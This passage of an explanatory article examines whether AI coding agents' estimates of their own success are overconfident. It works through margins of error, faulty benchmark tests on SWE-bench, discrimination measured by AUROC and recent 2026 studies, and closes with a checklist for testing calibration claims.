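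The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Pro. Ten models gave a new estimate after each action, such as running a command. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

Claude's estimates therefore rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different Claude models. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent observing it. The observer may have been rating the unfinished patch as it stood, which would explain why its estimates fell on successful attempts too.

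### Chance, ranking and bins

With only 100 tasks, chance can move a pass rate of 35% by about 9 points either way. The estimates also vary from task to task, so the margin of error for the overconfidence gap is slightly wider. It can be worked out from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The standard error of the gap is

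√((Brier score − gap²) / *N*),

where *N* is the number of tasks and the gap is a fraction. In the ordinary review, GPT's Brier score was 0.40, so the standard error is about 5 points and the 95% margin about 10. The margins for Gemini and Claude are about 12 and 10 points. All three gaps are more than three times their margins.

Regression to the mean can't create a gap in the overall average, because nobody chose or sorted the tasks by their results. But Kaddour and colleagues also report estimates sorted by result. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher, while on successful tasks only 11% were below 30%. They conclude that agents are 5.5 times as likely to be confident about a failure as to doubt a success. That ratio depends mostly on how high the estimates are overall. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and estimates 80% for each one is perfectly calibrated, yet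 all its failures would count as overconfident and none of its successes as underconfident.

In the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues, overconfidence falls across the ranking of Claude models, but this trend is hard to interpret because they ranked the models partly by accuracy on BigCodeBench and subtracted the same accuracy from confidence to measure overconfidence. With 1,140 tasks, luck moves a score by less than 3 points, so it has little effect. But the trend could still appear if confidence stayed nearly constant while accuracy rose. The improvement in discrimination is therefore better evidence that newer Claude models can predict their own limits.

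Binning doesn't affect the gap, which is calculated without bins. In the ordinary review, ECE was 42 points for GPT and 37 for Claude, only 3 or 4 points above their gaps. Gemini's was 66, 11 points above its gap, so some of the patches it rated low must have passed. Its ECE and Brier score are nearly the same as if it had rated 77 patches at 100% and the other 23 at 0%, without regard to which were correct.

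### Tasks that are harder than usual

Kaddour and colleagues didn't tell the agents how often similar agents fail on SWE-bench Pro. Suppose an agent succeeds on 73% of the programming tasks people usually give it and can't distinguish SWE-bench Pro tasks from those. If it predicted a 73% chance of success on every task, it would be calibrated in ordinary use but 38 points overconfident on this benchmark.

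The agents did have some clues, since they could read the code and the tasks called for changes of 107 lines across four files on average. The contract experiment is a more direct answer to this objection, because the models saw their own failures and still expected to succeed more than half the time.

But that experiment has its own selection problem. Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every original model had solved and 193 that every one had failed, and drew equally from the two groups to make the success rate 50%. Of all 464 tasks, 58% are solvable, so a model that was calibrated on them but couldn't tell the groups apart would start out 8 points overconfident. Feedback should have corrected this, but the models saw results only for the tasks they accepted, which may have been the easier ones.

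The gap between predicted and actual success also depends on when the researchers measured it. The highest pass rate on the public version of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An agent that passed 80% of the tasks and still predicted 73% would be underconfident.

### How many failed patches would have to be right

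The reviewing agents estimated whether a patch was correct, but the researchers graded it by whether it passed the hidden tests. If the tests reject correct patches, confident reviewers may have been right. Let *C* be the mean estimate and *S* the pass rate, both as fractions. If every patch that passed was correct, the share of failed patches that would have to be correct for the gap to vanish is

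(*C* − *S*) / (1 − *S*).

For GPT, this share is (0.73 − 0.35) / 0.65, or 58%. It is 71% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. If some of the patches that passed were wrong, these shares would have to be higher.

In an audit of SWE-bench Pro published in 2026, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

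Some of these faults don't make an agent look overconfident, because the tests are too lenient and accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents named it in 4.1%. That leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with faults that could cause good work to be rejected, such as tests that require details missing from the description. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a similar figure from another full audit, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

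If the tests in a quarter of the tasks reject every solution, and GPT would have solved those tasks as often as the others, then its 35 passes came from 75 sound tasks. Its true success rate would be 47% and its gap 26 points. This assumption favors the agents, because no model could have reached 80.3% if a quarter of the tasks were impossible to pass.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the patches. The tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. The correction for an imperfect judge would put GPT's true success rate at (0.35 − 0.085) / (0.76 − 0.085), or 39%.

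| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published gap | +38 points | +55 points | +34 points |
| Failed patches that must be correct to erase it | 58% | 71% | 47% |
| Gap if a quarter of the tasks reject everything | +26 points | +48 points | +25 points |
| Gap with Datacurve's error rates | +34 points | +57 points | +34 points |
| Gap if 24% of failed patches were correct | +25 points | +38 points | +19 points |

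The last row uses another possible reading of Datacurve's figures, in which 24% of the rejected patches were correct and 8.5% of the accepted ones were wrong. Even that 24% is about half the share that Claude would need and much less than the others would need.

Faulty tests therefore probably explain part of the gaps, perhaps a third of GPT's, but not all of the difference. The evidence that they aren't the full explanation is weakest for Claude. If the tests wrongly rejected correct work on 25 of the 100 tasks, and Claude solved all 25, only 9 points of its gap would remain, which chance could explain. But Claude would then have solved every task with faulty tests while passing only 36% of the other 75.

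Lenient tests have the opposite effect. When an incorrect patch passes, the agent's real success rate is lower, and its overconfidence greater, than the published figures suggest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that many tests barely checked the intended feature. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The audit also found a task whose tests required a known bug, so a correct patch would fail.

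### The tests behind the other experiments

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Verified, but only the 138 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of those tasks had serious faults. As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a sample chosen by failure can't show how common the faults are in the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure could easily be misused here because it is just above the 58% needed to erase GPT's gap on SWE-bench Pro.

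The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. o3 consistently passed the remaining 362, so their tests evidently accept at least some solutions. Tests that reject nearly everything can therefore add at most about 16 points to a gap on this benchmark. Such tests matter more for strong agents than for weak ones. If an agent passes 80% of the tasks and predicts that it will pass 92%, faulty tests could explain the whole gap only if 12 of its 20 failures per hundred tasks were correct work. The audit found enough faulty tasks to make that possible.

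Faulty tests can't explain why Claude Sonnet became more overconfident as it worked, because each task's final grade is the same at every step. But they might explain some of its loss of discrimination. Sonnet's estimates rose slowly on tasks it went on to fail, and some of that increase would have been justified if the tests had rejected correct patches.

SWE-bench Verified also accepts wrong patches, partly because it runs only the test files that the project's developers changed for the original fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's patches behaved differently from the reference solution, and reports that the model's score fell from 85.0% to 58.2% as a result.

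Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be right. In a study described by Wu and colleagues, reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved suspiciously and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. The developers of SWE-ABS found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on quirks of the reference solution, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a stricter standard, whether the software's maintainers would accept the patch. An agent that is calibrated on the benchmark's grades could predict a success rate well above its real one by that standard.

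No comparable audit of BigCodeBench seems to exist, but the results of Barkan and colleagues limit how much overconfidence impossible tests could fake. A test that rejects every solution must belong to one of the 193 tasks that all the original models failed. Those tasks make up 17% of the benchmark, so impossible tests could add at most 17 points to measured overconfidence in the first experiment. The effect could be larger in the contract experiment, where the same tasks supplied half of the contracts. If 30% of the 193 tasks had impossible tests, the false overconfidence would be about 5 points in the first experiment and 15 in the contract experiment.

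### A high gap and a weak ranking

Kaddour and colleagues' results on discrimination are much less certain than their results on the gaps. Their main finding is that agents discriminated better before starting the work than when reviewing the patch.

| | AUROC before the work | AUROC in the ordinary review | AUROC in the bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
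| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they are far wider than the differences between methods. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge this but find it suggestive that all three models predicted their success better before starting the work. If the two methods were equally good, three independent models would still all do better with the same one a quarter of the time. These models also worked on the same 100 tasks, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

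Faulty tests can hide discrimination, but the effect here is small. If grading errors are unrelated to confidence, they multiply AUROC's distance from 0.5 by one minus the sum of two shares, the share of failed patches that were correct and the share of passed patches that were wrong. Correcting for shares of 24% and 8.5% would raise GPT's AUROC in the ordinary review from 0.58 to about 0.62.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced all three gaps, but GPT's estimates fell about equally on patches that passed (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). Subtracting a fixed number from every estimate would have had about the same effect, and on easier tasks it would make a calibrated agent underconfident. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These two models may have become better at distinguishing failed patches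 from passing ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's ECE from 42 points to 1 with Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method that fits a curve to convert each estimate into a probability. The bug-finding prompt left ECE at 30 points. Even a calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 4 points on 100 new tasks with a single bin, so the researchers probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. Because GPT's estimates are so weakly related to which patches pass, the fitted curve must give nearly every patch a probability close to 35%. That removes the overconfidence but barely helps a programmer decide which patches to check.

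The paper also includes a smaller comparison, in which GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's patches on 25 tasks to test whether models favour their own work. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, which the paper describes as self-preference. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches passed more often over the full 100 tasks, so both models may have recognised the better work.

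### Agents from 2026

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is the best recent test of predicted success. It tested the large model GLM-5.2 and two small models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. Each model gave five estimates per task before starting, then tried it 32 times. Repeated attempts measure the chance of success on each task far better than a single attempt does.

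| | Success on TBLite | Mean estimate | Gap | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mean estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | +13 points | 62% | 77% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | +22 points | 32% | 56% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | +38 points | 22% | 63% | +41 points |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is harder than TBLite, and all three models' estimates fell 80% to 90% as much as their success rates did. Insensitivity to difficulty therefore explains little of their overconfidence. But between models, success rates on TBLite differ by 31 points and estimates by only 9, so the small models' larger gaps between estimated and actual success come mainly from failing more often.

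The gap also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the terminal. In a separate comparison on TBLite, GLM-5.2 succeeded 84% of the time with its best harness, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 25% of the time with its worst. The models had estimated their success from the task description alone, so if the same estimates are applied to those harnesses, GLM-5.2's gap would be about 2 points and Qwen's would be 55.

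Other recent results are mixed. *rTaste* (2026) had agents predict the outcomes of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low.

Discrimination varies just as much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested recent models as code reviewers that accept or reject a solution. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 92% of correct solutions and 77% of wrong ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 42% and 40%. If half of the solutions were correct, Opus would accept 85% of all solutions and look very overconfident. Astra would accept 41% and look cautious, even though its verdicts would be nearly useless for finding the mistakes.

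*EET* (2026) found much better discrimination on SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Patches with confidence above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the agent and model, while those with confidence below 40 passed 9% to 14% of the time. Where only 64% passed, confidence was still at least 26 points too high. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.83 for four models' stated confidence. The near-chance discrimination that Kaddour and colleagues found therefore does not hold for agents in general.

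Faulty tests may also affect studies of agents that judge each other's patches. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three judge models accepted failed patches 38 to 48 points more often on tasks that no other agent solved than on tasks that all of them solved. Hard tasks may be harder to judge, but if a faulty test rejects every agent's work, some of the accepted patches were correct. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the overconfidence gap on only the tasks that at least one other agent passed. This removes tests that nobody can satisfy, but it also removes the hardest tasks with sound tests, so a gap that remains is strong evidence of overconfidence.

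### Checking a claim in order

These checks start with the cheapest, and the first three need only the published estimates and grades.

1. Calculate the signed gap and its margin of error. If the claim rests on ECE alone, it doesn't yet show overconfidence.
2. Simulate a calibrated model on the same items, as when estimating the noise floor, but recalculate all the published statistics and not only ECE. With GPT's estimates from the ordinary review, such a model would pass about 73 of the 100 tasks and almost never fewer than 60, while GPT passed 35.
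3. If the claim is that weaker models or harder subjects show more overconfidence, rank them on one half of the items and measure the gap on the other. Then check whether confidence changes at all as accuracy changes.
4. Find out how the items got into the test and whether anyone removed some because of the results. Repeat the measurement on easier items, and for agents, with another harness.
5. Calculate what share of the failures would have to be correct to erase the gap. Then have people regrade random samples of failures and successes without seeing the confidences, and correct the accuracy for the errors they find. Fifty failures are enough to estimate the share to within about 14 points.
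6. Recalibrate the confidences on separate items and report AUROC with its confidence interval.
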